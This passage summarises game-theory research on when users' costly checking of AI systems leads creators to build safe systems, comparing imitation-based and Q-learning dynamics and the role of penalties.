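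The creator earns 4 each round the user adopts. Safety reduces its payoff by 0.5 every round, and an unsafe creator incurs a penalty v for each adoption. With v = 0.1, an unsafe creator earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but 0.39 a round from one who checks, because that user adopts only once. A safe creator earns 3.5 a round from either. If no users refuse outright, safety is therefore more profitable when at least 12 per cent of them check.

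But each user would prefer to leave the checking to others. When every creator is safe, users who never check get the highest payoff. At ε = 0.1, the trusting strategy outperforms always adopting only if fewer than 93 per cent of creators are safe. At ε = 0.5, that threshold falls to 48 per cent. Checking also protects users who don't check, but it reduces only the checkers' payoffs.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

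Bashir and colleagues first assumed that users and creators copy whoever is doing well. In a very large population with v = 0.1, creators became safe when users lost little payoff by checking. At ε = 0.5, the population cycled as users stopped checking, creators became unsafe, and users started checking again. At ε = 1, most users at first adopted without checking, creators took advantage, and users then abandoned the technology.

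In populations of 100 users and 100 creators, the trusting and distrusting strategies were the most common when ε was below about 0.2. Making these strategies available increased adoption at every monitoring cost.

Penalties could replace some of this vigilance. A population in which everyone adopts safe systems without checking is stable only if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety, which is 0.5 here. But if unsafe systems harm users, a population in which creators are unsafe and nobody adopts their systems is also stable, however high the penalty, because a creator without users gains nothing by paying for safety.

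The researchers then replaced imitation with Q-learning. Creators again produced safe systems when the cost of checking, ε, was low, and the market again collapsed when it was high. At ε = 1, where the imitators' market had collapsed, enough Q-learners still used the trusting strategy to keep creators producing safe systems. The Q-learners' market collapsed only at ε = 2.

Bashir and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Q-learners sometimes try strategies at random, so a few users always keep checking, whereas imitators can all end up with the same strategy. When the Q-learners explored in 10 per cent of choices instead of 1 per cent, 56 per cent of creators stayed safe even at ε = 2. With less exploration and a higher learning rate, all creators were unsafe by ε = 1, much as with imitation. A low learning rate also helped in Zheng and colleagues' trust game, but random actions reduced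 trust in that game.

The model leaves out the creator that users have most reason to fear, which makes safe systems until users trust it and then makes unsafe ones, though Perret and colleagues included such a strategy in their symmetric games. If such a creator met a trusting user in this model and became unsafe after three rounds, it would play about 3.5 unsafe rounds on average before the user noticed or the game ended. It would earn 2.4 a round, compared with 3.5 for staying safe, so checking a quarter of the time would be enough to deter it. It could still gain by becoming unsafe only in the final round, if it knew which round that was.
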